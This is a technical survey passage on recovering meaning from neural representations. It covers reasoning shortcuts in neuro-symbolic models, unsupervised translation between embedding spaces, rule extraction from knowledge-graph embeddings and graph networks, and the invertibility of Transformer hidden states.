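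Even the better colours gave a completely correct matching only 53% of the time. Crowding also causes errors. With human similarity judgements of 93 colours, the matching was roughly right but never perfect, because some pair of nearly identical colours always swapped places. Matching is even harder with the random codebooks of vector-symbolic architectures, because any two of their vectors lie about equally far apart, so almost any reshuffling of the names leaves the distances about the same.

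### When correct rules hide wrong concepts

The same ambiguity affects networks that learn concepts from examples. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) reviews systems in which a network turns an image into concepts and a reasoner then applies known rules to them. Training usually checks only the final answer.

Suppose a car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. A network that labels every pedestrian as a red light, and every red light as a pedestrian, still makes the car stop at the right time. The rule is correct, but the network's concepts are wrong. Marconato and colleagues call this a *reasoning shortcut*. The error becomes dangerous when somebody reuses the network with other rules. An ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency would drive on with pedestrians in the road, because the network labels them as red lights.

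To state the condition, let $g$ be the true values of the concepts, $\beta(g)$ the answer that the rules give, and $\alpha(g)$ the values that the network reports. A mapping $\alpha$ that the network can learn is a reasoning shortcut if it differs from the identity and

$$\beta(\alpha(g))=\beta(g)\quad\text{for every } g \text{ in the training data.}$$

This is again a question of injectivity, this time of the rules. If $\beta$ gives two combinations of concepts the same answer, a sufficiently flexible network can confuse them without penalty, even with unlimited data. Some shortcuts are symmetries, such as swapping red lights and pedestrians, but the network may also merge the two by reporting a red light in both cases.

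We can count the shortcuts that always report one definite combination. If $M$ combinations lead to the same answer, the network can map each of them to any of the $M$, so there are $M^M$ possible mappings. To get the total, we multiply these numbers over all the answers and subtract 1 for the correct mapping. This assumes that the training data contain every combination and that the network can learn any mapping. For the car, one combination leads to "go" and three lead to "stop", so there are $1^1\cdot 3^3-1=26$ shortcuts.

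Marconato and colleagues work through XOR, the task of telling whether two bits differ. The answer is "no" for 00 and 11, and "yes" for 01 and 10. That makes $2^2\cdot 2^2-1=15$ shortcuts. If the network has to process each bit separately, only one remains, which swaps 0 and 1. Asking for the sum of the bits instead of XOR removes that one too, because 0 + 0 and 1 + 1 have different sums.

### Removing the shortcuts

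More varied examples can serve the same purpose as the extra fact about Bob. Suppose a network reads handwritten digits one at a time and is trained only on the sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 2 + 3 = 5. It could read the digits 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 4, 1, 3 and 6 and still get both sums right. Adding the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 3 + 5 = 8 rules this out. The network must read 5 correctly to get 5 + 5 = 10. Then 4 + 5 = 9 determines how it must read 4, 3 + 5 = 8 determines 3, and 2 + 3 = 5 determines 2.

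A second task can also help, but only if it doesn't share the first task's symmetry. Marconato and colleagues suggest training on products together with sums, and mistakenly state that only the intended reading then fits the two original examples. Multiplication ignores order, like addition, so a network that reads every 4 as a 5 and every 5 as a 4 still gets the sum 9 and the product 20.

Other remedies remove only some of the shortcuts:

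- **Extra rules.** A rule that red and green lights never appear together can separate red lights from pedestrians, if the data include pedestrians at green lights. For addition there is no rule to add without changing what addition means.
- **Reconstruction.** If the network must also redraw the image from its concepts, it can't merge two digits, but it can still swap them.
- **Labels for concepts.** These are the most direct remedy and amount to restoring part of the codebook. In the worst case, ruling out every shortcut takes labels for every combination of concepts. A few labelled examples per concept can do as well if the network's vectors for different concepts form separate clusters.

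Marconato and colleagues list four strategies, including labels for concepts, that researchers have tried on a real driving dataset. None prevented all shortcuts there.

Naming a network's concepts after training can correct swapped labels. If the network outputs "red light" exactly when there is a pedestrian and vice versa, we can exchange the two labels. But renaming can't separate concepts that the network has merged into one. Training several networks and comparing them can expose some of the remaining shortcuts, since different networks are likely to learn different ones. Agreement between them is weaker evidence, because they may all have learned the same wrong concepts.

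### Borrowing labels from another space

A knowledge base with rich structure usually has few symmetries. Suppose it has 20 individuals and one relation, and a coin toss decides whether each possible fact holds. Bob and Cara are interchangeable only if 38 pairs of coin tosses match, two pairs for each of the other 18 people and two for the facts that involve only Bob and Cara. The chance that any of the 190 pairs of people is interchangeable is then less than one in a billion. But real knowledge bases are much sparser than this. If the only recorded fact about each of two siblings is who their mother is, they stay interchangeable no matter how many other people the knowledge base contains.

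Even an asymmetric shape has to be compared with something labelled, such as the facts or a second embedding whose names we know. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) analyse networks that learn to give similar vectors to two observations of the same scene. They prove that, under idealised conditions, separately trained networks of this kind learn the same embedding except for a rotation (which may include a reflection). In $k$ dimensions, $k$ known pairs of vectors in general position determine the rotation. If two 300-dimensional embeddings of FB15k-237 differed only by such a rotation, 300 known names would be enough to recover the other 14,241. TransE has no such guarantee, because differently shaped arrangements can reach the same loss.

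Without any known pairs, averages and correlations don't help in these networks, because training gives the cloud of vectors the same spread in every direction, and rotating the cloud doesn't change that. A decoder has to use finer features of the cloud's shape. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that such features can be enough for models that embed text. Its method, vec2vec, translates vectors from an unknown model into the space of a model that anybody can query. The decoder can then make its own codebook by embedding any texts with the second model.

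Vec2vec learns a translation in each direction, through a shared space in the middle. The training loss has four main parts:

1. Other networks try to tell translated vectors from real ones, and the translator learns to fool them. This makes the translated cloud look right as a whole, but individual vectors could still land in each other's places.
2. Sending a vector into the shared space and back to its own space must return roughly the same vector.
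3. So must translating it into the other model's space and back.
4. Translation must preserve the dot products between vectors, and so the shape of the cloud.

If the cloud of vectors had an exact symmetry, a translation that also rearranged the vectors by that symmetry would satisfy all four parts equally well. The method therefore depends on text embeddings being asymmetric in the same way across different models.

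Jha and colleagues trained it on two separate sets of a million text passages from a collection of search questions and Wikipedia answers, one set for each model. They tested how often a new text's translated vector was closest to the other model's vector for the same text, usually among 8,192 candidates. "Related" models in the table are built on the same pre-trained network.

| Test | vec2vec | No translation |
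|---|---|---|
| Same collection, related models | 99–100% | 99–100% |
| Same collection, unrelated models | 82–100% | 0% |
| Tweets (800 candidates), unrelated models | 53–100% | 0% |
| Medical records, unrelated models | 1–60% | 0% |
| Same collection, to or from CLIP, a model trained on images and text | 0–72% | Not possible |

The results for related models are weak evidence, since their vectors already matched without translation. The results for unrelated models are impressive, because a random guess among 8,192 candidates would be right only about 0.01% of the time. Performance drops sharply on medical records, which differ most from the training texts.

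Training was also unreliable. Only 3 of 15 runs on unrelated models reached 80% accuracy within a fixed number of passes through the data, and Jha and colleagues used the best of several runs for their main results. Someone with no known pairs can't measure accuracy, so they would need another way to tell which run had worked. Having less data also lowered accuracy. For one pair of models, it fell from 92% to 81% when one side was cut to 50,000 vectors, and to 1% when that side was cut to 10,000.

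Finding the right match is also easier than recovering a text from scratch. Jha and colleagues ran a text-reconstruction method on the translated vectors of 50 company emails. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, classified 80% of the reconstructions for the best pair of models as revealing some information about the original. The samples in the paper are loose paraphrases with an occasional correct name or topic.

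A later method, Dar's *mini-vec2vec* (2025), avoids most of the instability. It groups each model's vectors into 20 clusters, then matches clusters across models by how similar each is to the others in its own model, much as Xu and Kanan match colours. The matched clusters give a rough rotation, which repeated nearest-neighbour matching then refines. With about 26,000 vectors per model, the method found the right match 96% to 100% of the time for the same text models, excluding CLIP. It took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec took one to seven days on a graphics processor. The two models embedded different sentences, but these came from the same collection, and Dar didn't repeat the tests on tweets or medical records.

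Similar results are appearing outside text. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) reports that rotations found without paired samples can translate between embeddings of brain scans from different people looking at photographs. Balestriero and LeCun aligned a text encoder with an image encoder, also without pairs. The correct label ranked in the top five of 100 image categories 64% of the time, compared with 5% by chance.

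Names are harder to recover from embeddings of a knowledge base than from text embeddings. Different text models can produce similar embeddings because they have all learned from the same language, whereas two embeddings of people in a family tree share only the facts they were trained on. Knowledge-base embeddings also contain fewer vectors. FB15k-237 would supply little more than half as many as Dar used for each model. Decoding would also require a labelled embedding of the same or a very similar knowledge base, and even then, names could only be assigned by guesswork to siblings whom the facts don't distinguish.

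## Recovering rules from the vectors of relations

If the codebook is available again, a decoder knows which vector belongs to motherOf and which to fatherOf, and it can look for rules. "The mother of a father is a grandmother" mentions no individuals, so if an embedding contains this rule, it should show in the vectors of the three relations. Often the knowledge base contains only facts, and the rule is a regularity learned from them during training.

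### How a rule shows in the geometry

On the family's number line, motherOf is −3 and fatherOf is −5. If the knowledge base gains grandmotherOf(Ann, Cara), the vector for grandmotherOf has to be the step from 6 to −2, which is −8, the sum of the other two. In any TransE embedding with $\mathbf{r}_1+\mathbf{r}_2=\mathbf{r}_3$, two facts that fit perfectly imply a third:

$$\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{r}_1=\mathbf{t},\quad \mathbf{t}+\mathbf{r}_2=\mathbf{u}\quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathbf{h}+\mathbf{r}_3=\mathbf{u}.$$

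This is true for every vector $\mathbf{h}$, so the rule also covers individuals who join the knowledge base later.

In *bilinear* models, each relation has a matrix $M_r$, and the score of a fact is $\mathbf{h}^{\top}M_r\mathbf{t}$. Relations combine by matrix multiplication. If the matrix for motherOf turns Ann's vector into Bob's, and the matrix for fatherOf turns Bob's into Cara's, then the product of the two matrices turns Ann's into Cara's. The rule that a father's mother is a grandmother therefore appears as a product close to the matrix for grandmotherOf.

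The rule does not require an exact match. In TransE, an exact match would mean that fatherOf + motherOf and motherOf + motherOf both equal grandmotherOf, because the mother of either parent is a grandmother. The vectors for motherOf and fatherOf would then have to be identical.

Regions avoid this because they need only contain one another. Let motherOf accept any step from −4 to −2, and fatherOf any step from −6 to −4. "Mother of a father" then covers −10 to −6, and "mother of a mother" covers −8 to −4. If grandmotherOf accepts everything from −10 to −4, both rules hold and the two parents stay distinct. Charpenay and Schockaert (2024), in *Capturing Knowledge Graphs and Rules with Octagon Embeddings*, state the general condition. Each relation $r$ has a region $X_r$ of pairs of vectors, and composing two regions gives

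$$X_{1}\diamond X_{2}=\{(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{u}) \mid (\mathbf{h},\mathbf{t})\in X_{1}\text{ and }(\mathbf{t},\mathbf{u})\in X_{2}\text{ for some }\mathbf{t}\}.$$

The embedding captures the rule if $X_1\diamond X_2$ lies inside $X_3$.

### EmbedRule and AMIE

Yang, Yih and colleagues (2014), in *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases*, turned the first two of these ideas into an algorithm, EmbedRule. It looks for chain rules, whose conditions form a path from one individual to another and whose conclusion joins the two ends. For each relation $r$ that could be the conclusion, it works as follows:

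1. Keep as possible first relations only those that share some subjects with $r$, and as possible last relations only those that share some objects with it.
2. List the chains of two or three relations in which each relation's objects overlap with the next one's subjects.
3. Add the vectors along each chain, or multiply the matrices.
4. Keep the 100 chains whose result lies nearest to the vector or matrix of $r$.
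5. Drop those beyond a fixed distance, sort the rest, and cut the list at the largest gap between neighbouring distances.
6. Rank the surviving rules by confidence, the share of their predictions that the known facts confirm.

Only steps 3 to 5 decode anything. The type checks at the start and the ranking at the end use the facts, so the experiment tested whether relation vectors are useful for picking candidate rules, which is a weaker test than decoding finished rules from the vectors alone.

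Yang and colleagues ran EmbedRule on an extract of Freebase with 485,741 facts and 373 relations. It selected about 3,900 rules from 60,020 possible chains of two relations, and about 2,000 from 2,156,391 possible chains of three. They compared it with AMIE, a leading rule miner at the time, which searches the facts directly. With its default settings, AMIE found 3,952 two-relation rules of the same form. They then measured how many of the new facts predicted by the top rules were correct, using held-out facts and looking up the top 30 unseen predictions on Wikipedia.

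Over roughly the first 10,000 predictions, rules from the bilinear embeddings were consistently more accurate than AMIE's. Rules found by adding TransE vectors did worse than those found by multiplying matrices. EmbedRule took two minutes and AMIE took nine, but AMIE's time included mining one-relation rules. All the bilinear versions, but not AMIE, found the rule that a television programme's language is the official language of its country of origin.

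The comparison with other rule miners is now out of date, but the result still matters because it shows that the vectors of 373 relations held enough information to find good rules without a search through half a million facts. The theory behind step 3 is less secure, because it assumes that a relation's matrix turns one individual's unit vector into another's. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their trained embeddings may not meet this assumption.

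### Mother of a father, father of a mother

An embedding that adds relation vectors gives "mother of a father" and "father of a mother" the same code, because −3 and −5 sum to −8 in either order. Any decoder that finds the correct rule, that the mother of a father is a grandmother, must therefore also find the false rule that the father of a mother is a grandmother. Wider intervals don't help. Charpenay and Schockaert show that with TransE-style intervals, a chain rule holds exactly when the sum of the lower limits and the sum of the upper limits both fall within the conclusion's limits, and these sums don't depend on the order of the relations.

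Multiplication also loses the order of relations in a chain if the matrices are diagonal, with zeros everywhere except on the diagonal. DistMult, the bilinear model that Yang and colleagues favoured for link prediction, uses such matrices. Multiplying two of them just multiplies matching entries, so the order makes no difference. DistMult also gives a fact the same score when its two individuals are swapped. ComplEx can score the two orders differently, but its relation vectors still multiply entry by entry, so it too loses the order of relations in a chain.

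Full matrices can record the order. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

In the Freebase experiment, full matrices outperformed diagonal ones on the top three-relation rules but not on shorter ones. Diagonal matrices can't distinguish the order of relations, but the type checks probably hid much of this problem. For example, "born in a city" followed by "city of a country" gives a nationality. The reversed chain fails at the second step because it reaches a country, while "born in a city" must start from a person. In a family tree, every relation runs from person to person, so the checks remove nothing.

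Ignoring the order of relations also causes problems when building rules into the vectors. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Graph Reasoning with Logics and Embeddings*, describe methods such as PTransE, which trains the combined vector of a path to lie near the vector of the conclusion. If the vectors are combined by addition, training in a rule also trains in the rule that has the same relations in reverse order and the same conclusion.

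*RulE* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) gives each rule its own vector. It represents relations as rotations, so chaining relations adds their angles, and the rule's vector makes up the difference between that sum and the conclusion. The default version ignores order, so "sister's mother" and "mother's sister" have the same sum. A variant that takes position into account did slightly better on some datasets. Because the rule's vector can absorb any mismatch, a good fit is less informative. Tang and colleagues note that, trained on rules alone, the method could fit all of them perfectly and learn nothing. Only training on facts, which share the same relation vectors, prevents this.

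### Sets of rules that do not fit

Representing a whole set of rules takes more than recording the order of a chain. In *From Knowledge Graph Embedding to Ontology Embedding?*, Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert (2018) asked which sets of rules common embeddings can represent. They fixed a threshold for each relation, so that every fact was either true or false, and required a rule to hold for all vectors rather than just those of the named individuals.

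Translations fail on a small example. Suppose anyone married to a wife is a husband, every wife has a husband who is married to her, and nobody is both a husband and a wife. Let the husbands form a convex region, and take a wife at point $\mathbf{q}$:

1. Some husband stands at $\mathbf{p}$, and the step $\mathbf{r}=\mathbf{q}-\mathbf{p}$ counts as "married to".
2. The same step leads from $\mathbf{q}$ to $\mathbf{q}+\mathbf{r}$, so the wife is married to whoever is there, and that point must belong to the husbands.
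3. Her own point lies halfway between $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{q}+\mathbf{r}$, so by convexity she is a husband too.

The only way out is to have no wives.

Bilinear models fail on something even simpler. Let motherOf and fatherOf both imply parentOf. If we fix the first individual, each relation accepts the second individuals on one side of a flat boundary. One such half-space lies inside another only if their boundaries are parallel. Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert prove that, apart from trivial cases, the matrices for motherOf and parentOf must therefore be multiples of each other, and the same goes for fatherOf. All three relations then use the same score with different cut-offs, so either every mother of a child is also its father or the reverse. (Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert draw a slightly weaker conclusion, that the relations below parentOf form at most two such chains.)

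This limit also applies to ComplEx, even though ComplEx can store any set of facts. It could record that Ann is both Bob's mother and his parent, and do the same for every other mother in the knowledge base. But its relation vectors would not guarantee that a mother added later is also a parent, so the rule that mothers are parents could not be decoded from them.

Arbitrary convex regions can do much better, because they can represent every set of *quasi-chained* rules, in which each condition shares at most one variable with the conditions before it. The grandmother rule is quasi-chained because its two conditions share only the father. The earlier rule that nobody phones a person they dress is not, because both conditions mention the same two people, and convex regions fail in that case.

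The proof takes a finite model of the knowledge base, gives each individual in it a separate axis, and makes each relation the convex hull of its pairs. The number of dimensions can generally be reduced by at most one, so the embedding needs about as many dimensions as the model has individuals. The geometry also satisfies every quasi-chained rule that is true in the model. Because the model need not be canonical, a decoder could recover rules that the knowledge base does not entail.

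### Region models since 2024

It is usually clear how to make an embedding capture a given rule, but it is hard to make it capture only the rules that follow from the given ones. Schockaert's keynote at the KI 2026 conference, *Geometric Representations of Relational Knowledge for Neuro-symbolic Reasoning*, described this as the main difficulty. Capturing only the rules that follow is strong faithfulness applied to relations instead of concepts.

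Arbitrary convex regions need far too many parameters to train, so practical models build each relation from simple two-dimensional shapes, one for each coordinate. The choice of shape affects which rules a model can capture. In BoxE, which uses boxes and bumps, each relation compares one individual's position with the other's bump. A chain of two relations links position to bump and then bump to position, so it compares positions with positions, which no single relation does. Charpenay and Schockaert conclude that BoxE can capture a chain rule only in trivial cases, such as when one of the relations never holds. BoxE still does well on standard link-prediction benchmarks, so good results there are not evidence that an embedding contains such rules.

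Charpenay and Schockaert use octagons instead, which limit $x$, $y$, $y-x$ and $x+y$ for each pair of coordinates. Composing two octagons gives another octagon, so a program can check a chain rule directly. They prove that octagons can capture exactly the chain rules that follow from a given set if no relation occurs twice in any of the nontrivial ones. Family rules can violate this condition, such as the rules that a parent's parent is a grandparent and that a grandparent's grandparent is a great-great-grandparent. Every octagon embedding that satisfies both of these rules also satisfies some chain rule that does not follow from them.

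*Less Is MuRE* (Charpenay and Schockaert, 2025) analyses a version of MuRE, a simpler model that scales each coordinate as well as shifting it. This means it can distinguish the order in which relations are applied. For example, if motherOf doubles a number and fatherOf adds 1, applying motherOf first turns $x$ into $2x+1$, while applying fatherOf first turns it into $2x+2$. With all individuals confined to a bounded region, MuRE captures the same sets of chain rules as octagons, using three parameters per coordinate instead of eight. It can represent transitive relations, such as "ancestor of", only approximately.

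Some limits apply to every model of this type whose shapes are convex. *Faithful Relational Reasoning with Region-based Embeddings* (2026), also by Charpenay and Schockaert, presents several of them, and the keynote gave an example that is easy to follow with "parent of" as the basic step. Let A, B and C be three further relations:

- A holds across one step and across three.
- B holds across two steps and across three.
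- C holds across one step, across two As in a row and across two Bs in a row.

It follows that C holds across one, two, four, five and six steps. C need not hold across three steps, but in every convex model of this type it does. On the number line, if one step is −3, the interval for C must contain −3, −6, −12, −15 and −18, so it also contains −9, the value for three steps.

One escape is to compare different coordinates with each other. Pavlović, Sallinger and Schockaert (2024), in *Differentiable Reasoning about Knowledge Graphs with Region-based Graph Neural Networks*, do this in a model called RESHUFFLE, whose final version appeared as *Faithful Differentiable Reasoning with Reshuffled Region-based Embeddings* (2025). A relation is a list of requirements that some coordinate of the first individual must not exceed some coordinate of the second. Suppose motherOf requires the mother's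 coordinate 1 to be at most the child's coordinate 2, and fatherOf requires the father's coordinate 2 to be at most the child's coordinate 3. For the mother of a father we get

$$x_1\le y_2\le z_3,$$

and if grandmotherOf requires exactly $x_1\le z_3$, the rule holds. In the reverse order, the requirements are $x_2\le y_3$ and $y_1\le z_2$. They have no coordinate in common, so they imply nothing about a grandmother.

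For any set of chain rules, there are lists of requirements that capture exactly what follows within a chosen number of inference steps. The keynote reported similar results for shapes made of several separate lines, and for systems that use one set of regions to place the individuals and another to read off the facts. These results prove that suitable vectors exist. Schockaert warned that such constructions typically need unrealistically many dimensions, and that some are unstable, so tiny changes in a coordinate can have large effects. A decoder for an unstable construction would have as little margin for error as with the numbering of all knowledge bases. Training adds a further difficulty because RESHUFFLE learns soft weights that only approximate its lists of requirements, and a reader has to round them before reading off a rule.

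### Rules with blanks to fill in

Other systems learn rules as separate objects. One is the *neural theorem prover*, which Rocktäschel and Riedel introduced in 2017. To prove grandmotherOf(Ann, Cara), an ordinary prover looks for a rule whose conclusion has that exact relation name, then tries to prove the rule's conditions. The neural version, as Schockaert and Gutiérrez-Basulto describe it, compares vectors instead of requiring an exact match. A rule about nanaOf can then help prove a fact about grandmotherOf, with a penalty that depends on how different the two relations' vectors are.

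This makes it possible to learn a rule from a template such as

$$\theta_1(x,y)\wedge\theta_2(y,z)\rightarrow\theta_3(x,z),$$

where each $\theta$ is a vector with no name. Training moves the three vectors until the template helps to prove known facts. The decoder then replaces each by the nearest relation name in the codebook, perhaps motherOf, fatherOf and grandmotherOf. This is the same clean-up as in vector-symbolic architectures. Because each position has its own vector, the order of the chain survives.

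The prover reasons with the learned vectors, but the reader sees the rounded names. If $\theta_1$ ends up halfway between auntOf and uncleOf, the decoder has to choose one, although the prover matches both equally well. *GLIDR* (2025), which presents a more recent rule learner, reports a similar case in which a rule for "niece" extracted from a family dataset seemed to fall between an uncle's niece and an aunt's niece. None of the extraction methods tested there worked best for every rule.

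Neural-LP, from *Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning* (2017), uses weights instead of nearest names. At each step of a chain it spreads its attention over all the relations, and the confidence of a rule is the product of the weights along it. Suppose it learns who is a sister-in-law. Two rules are right: the sister of a spouse, and the wife of a brother. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4 at each step, the confidences are:

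| | then spouseOf (0.6) | then brotherOf (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| sisterOf (0.6) | 0.36, correct | 0.24, wrong |
| wifeOf (0.4) | 0.24, wrong | 0.16, correct |

Both wrong rules outrank the second correct one. *DRUM* (2019) proves that this is unavoidable in Neural-LP for rules of the maximum length, because the rule with the second-highest confidence must share a condition with the top one. In its examples, two of Neural-LP's top three rules for "wife" were wrong, as were two of the top three for "son", including one that a brother is a son. The paper's method, also called DRUM, removes the restriction, and human annotators got further down its lists before finding a rule they considered wrong.

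### Does the model obey the rule?

The annotators judged whether the rules were true of families, not whether they described what the network computes. The two judgments can differ, since a network's computation may match a rule that is false of families or fail to match one that is true.

Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, give the definitions that this line of work uses. For any set of facts $D$, let $T_{\alpha}(D)$ be the facts that the extracted rules $\alpha$ derive from it, and $T_{\mathcal N}(D)$ the facts that the model $\mathcal N$ predicts. The rules are

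$$\textit{sound}\text{ if }T_{\alpha}(D)\subseteq T_{\mathcal N}(D),\qquad \textit{complete}\text{ if }T_{\mathcal N}(D)\subseteq T_{\alpha}(D),\qquad\text{for every } D.$$

So sound rules never derive a fact that the model would not predict, and complete rules account for all its predictions. If both hold, the rules are an exact decoding of the model's behaviour. (For embedding methods, the same two words earlier meant something else.)

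By this standard, the usual ways of reading rules from Neural-LP, DRUM and neural theorem provers are neither sound nor complete. Morris and colleagues report that Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik (2022) and Wang and colleagues (2023) established this. According to *GLIDR*, one cause in Neural-LP and DRUM is that they count paths. For example, if each path from a grandmother to a child adds 0.4 to a score and the model predicts a fact at 0.5, a rule can derive a fact from one path that the model does not predict, so the rule is unsound. Two paths through two different unsound rules can together produce a prediction that no sound rule explains, so the list of rules is also incomplete. The same two groups showed how to adapt Neural-LP and DRUM so that the extracted rules are both sound and complete.

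### Graph networks that break every rule

A graph neural network computes vectors for individuals from the facts around them. In each layer, an individual's new vector combines its old one with those of its neighbours, using a separate weight matrix for each relation. Because the network learns these weights rather than a fixed vector for each person, it can be applied to a family that was not in its training data.

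The rules considered here are *monotonic*, meaning that adding facts never cancels a conclusion. A network also has this property if its weights are never negative and its layers use suitable functions, which makes it easy to check whether the network follows a given rule. For the grandmother rule, one assigns the variables $x$, $y$ and $z$ to three made-up individuals in each of the 27 possible ways, runs the network on the two resulting facts, and checks whether it predicts the conclusion. Apart from the individuals' names, there are only five different cases, because all that matters is which variables refer to the same person. Any set of facts that satisfies the rule's conditions contains a copy of one of these five, and further facts can't reverse the prediction, so five runs are enough to check the rule for every possible knowledge base.

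This guarantee doesn't hold if the network has negative weights. Suppose a network gives Ann 2 points for each child, subtracts 1 for each colleague, and classifies her as a Parent if she has at least 1 point. With one child and no colleagues, she has 2 points and is classified as a Parent, but adding two colleagues lowers her score to 0, so she no longer is. The rule "Whoever has a child is a Parent" is therefore unsound for this network, even if the rule gave the right answer for everyone in the training data.

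Morris and colleagues trained relational graph convolutional networks (R-GCNs), a popular type that allows negative weights, on standard benchmarks and on datasets generated from known rules. They found that no rule of this kind was sound for the trained networks, because every output was of a type for which no sound rule can exist. The networks' accuracy was still often high and sometimes nearly perfect, including on data generated entirely by monotonic rules.

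Soundness is a strict test because a rule fails it if the network breaks the rule on even one knowledge base, such as a contrived one in which Ann has thousands of colleagues. An R-GCN might follow the grandmother rule in every family anyone will ever record, and the rule could still be unsound. It would then describe the network only on familiar data, and nobody could tell from the rule where it stops being accurate.

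Morris and colleagues could obtain sound rules by setting near-zero weights to exactly zero during training. The higher they set the cut-off, the more sound rules they found and the less accurate the network became. Requiring non-negative weights from the start seems to reduce accuracy less. Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau (2025), in *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions*, did this for networks that pass their vectors to a scoring formula, as most do when predicting links. Compared with unrestricted models, performance dropped slightly or even rose, and they obtained many sound rules. For some of these networks, they also give a procedure that produces a finite set of rules equivalent to the whole model.

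The formula must also be monotonic, which rules out TransE. Its score $-\lVert\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{r}-\mathbf{t}\rVert$ can fall when an entry of $\mathbf{h}$ rises, whatever the value of $\mathbf{r}$. DistMult and full bilinear models qualify if their entries are non-negative. However, DistMult gives a triple the same score when its two entities are swapped, and this symmetry carries over to the rules. If "the mother of a father is a grandmother" is sound for such a network, so is the rule with the reverse conclusion, that the grandchild is the grandmother's grandmother.

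Sound extraction can expose such nonsense, which a search for plausible rules would miss. *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (2025) studied graph neural networks that average over neighbours and found sound rules with no conditions, an average of 2 on one dataset and 29 on an extract of Freebase. A network with such a rule predicts the conclusion whatever the facts are. On three other datasets the method found almost no sound monotonic rules, although one of the three had been filled with the consequences of monotonic rules. The paper attributes this to its way of turning facts into a graph, which severely restricts the form such rules can take, so the shortage may be due to the rule language as much as to what the networks learned.

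## Recovering a language model's input from its hidden states

People can also give a neural network facts and rules as ordinary text. A language model splits the text, called a *prompt*, into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Every layer gives each token a vector, its *hidden state*. In a *decoder-only* Transformer, the design behind most chatbots, this state depends only on the token and the ones before it. So only the last token's state can reflect the whole prompt, and the model predicts the next token from it.

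Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with probability 1, a decoder-only Transformer gives different prompts different last-token hidden states. These states therefore preserve the prompt's wording, whereas embeddings built from meaning have to give "Parent and Person" and "Person and Parent" the same vector.

### Why collisions have probability zero

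Several parts of a Transformer do discard information. Layer normalisation, for example, rescales each vector to a standard size, so it gives (1, −1) and (2, −2) practically the same output. But the model only has to separate a finite number of prompts, because its vocabulary and the length of its input are both limited. The proof uses this as follows:

1. Take two different prompts $s$ and $s'$. Let $\theta$ stand for all the model's weights and $\mathbf{r}$ for the last-token state, and define $h(\theta)=\lVert \mathbf{r}(s;\theta)-\mathbf{r}(s';\theta)\rVert^2$. The prompts collide when $h(\theta)=0$.
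2. Every component of the model is *real-analytic* in the weights, which means that a power series gives its value near any point. So $h$ is real-analytic too.
3. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. For example, $x^2-y^2$ is zero only on two lines, and a point chosen at random in the plane has no chance of landing exactly on them.
4. One choice of weights that separates the prompts is enough to show that $h$ is not zero everywhere. If the prompts end differently, the weights can make the last state depend only on the last token and its position. If they differ earlier, the weights can make the last position copy information from the first token that differs.
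5. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the weights that cause any collision at all still form a set of measure zero. Random starting weights avoid it with probability 1.
6. A step of gradient descent, $\theta\mapsto\theta-\eta\nabla L(\theta)$, could create collisions with positive probability only by squashing a region that has volume into a set that has none. Outside a set of measure zero, this map can stretch and bend regions but not squash them. Training for any fixed number of steps therefore keeps the probability at 1.

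The proof requires smooth activation functions, the nonlinear functions inside each layer. All 18 models that Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed use suitable ones. Someone could still create collisions deliberately, for instance by giving two tokens identical vectors.

The more serious assumption is exact arithmetic. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the theorem to every layer and to a wider range of training methods, but notes that it doesn't cover common practices such as clipping gradients or updating weights at low precision. On a computer, the possible weights form a finite grid, which has measure zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the points on it.

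Real models must have collisions among long prompts, because there are more possible prompts than possible states. A last-token state in Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. A token from the model's vocabulary of about 128,000 takes about 17 bits to specify, so possible prompts outnumber possible states beyond roughly 3,900 tokens. The model accepts prompts of up to about 128,000 tokens. Almost all of these prompts are gibberish, though, so we can't tell from this count whether any two texts that people would actually write collide.

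### Looking for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions in six language models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, code and other text, and compared the last-token states of every pair, about five billion comparisons. They found no collisions. The smallest distances for four of the models were far above the 0.000001 that they treated as a collision:

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
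|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

The final-layer values are somewhat uncertain, because elsewhere the paper gives 1.274 for Llama and 1.136 for Mistral. The closest pairs inspected in the paper were nearly identical pieces of code, often differing only in trailing blank lines.

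Five billion pairs are a tiny fraction of all possible pairs, and the prompts in most of them have little in common. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore ran a second test on cases where a collision seemed more likely. They took the ten prompts whose states lay closest to another prompt's, added every token in the vocabulary to each, one at a time, and compared the resulting states. For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, this gave about 343 billion pairs, again with no collisions.

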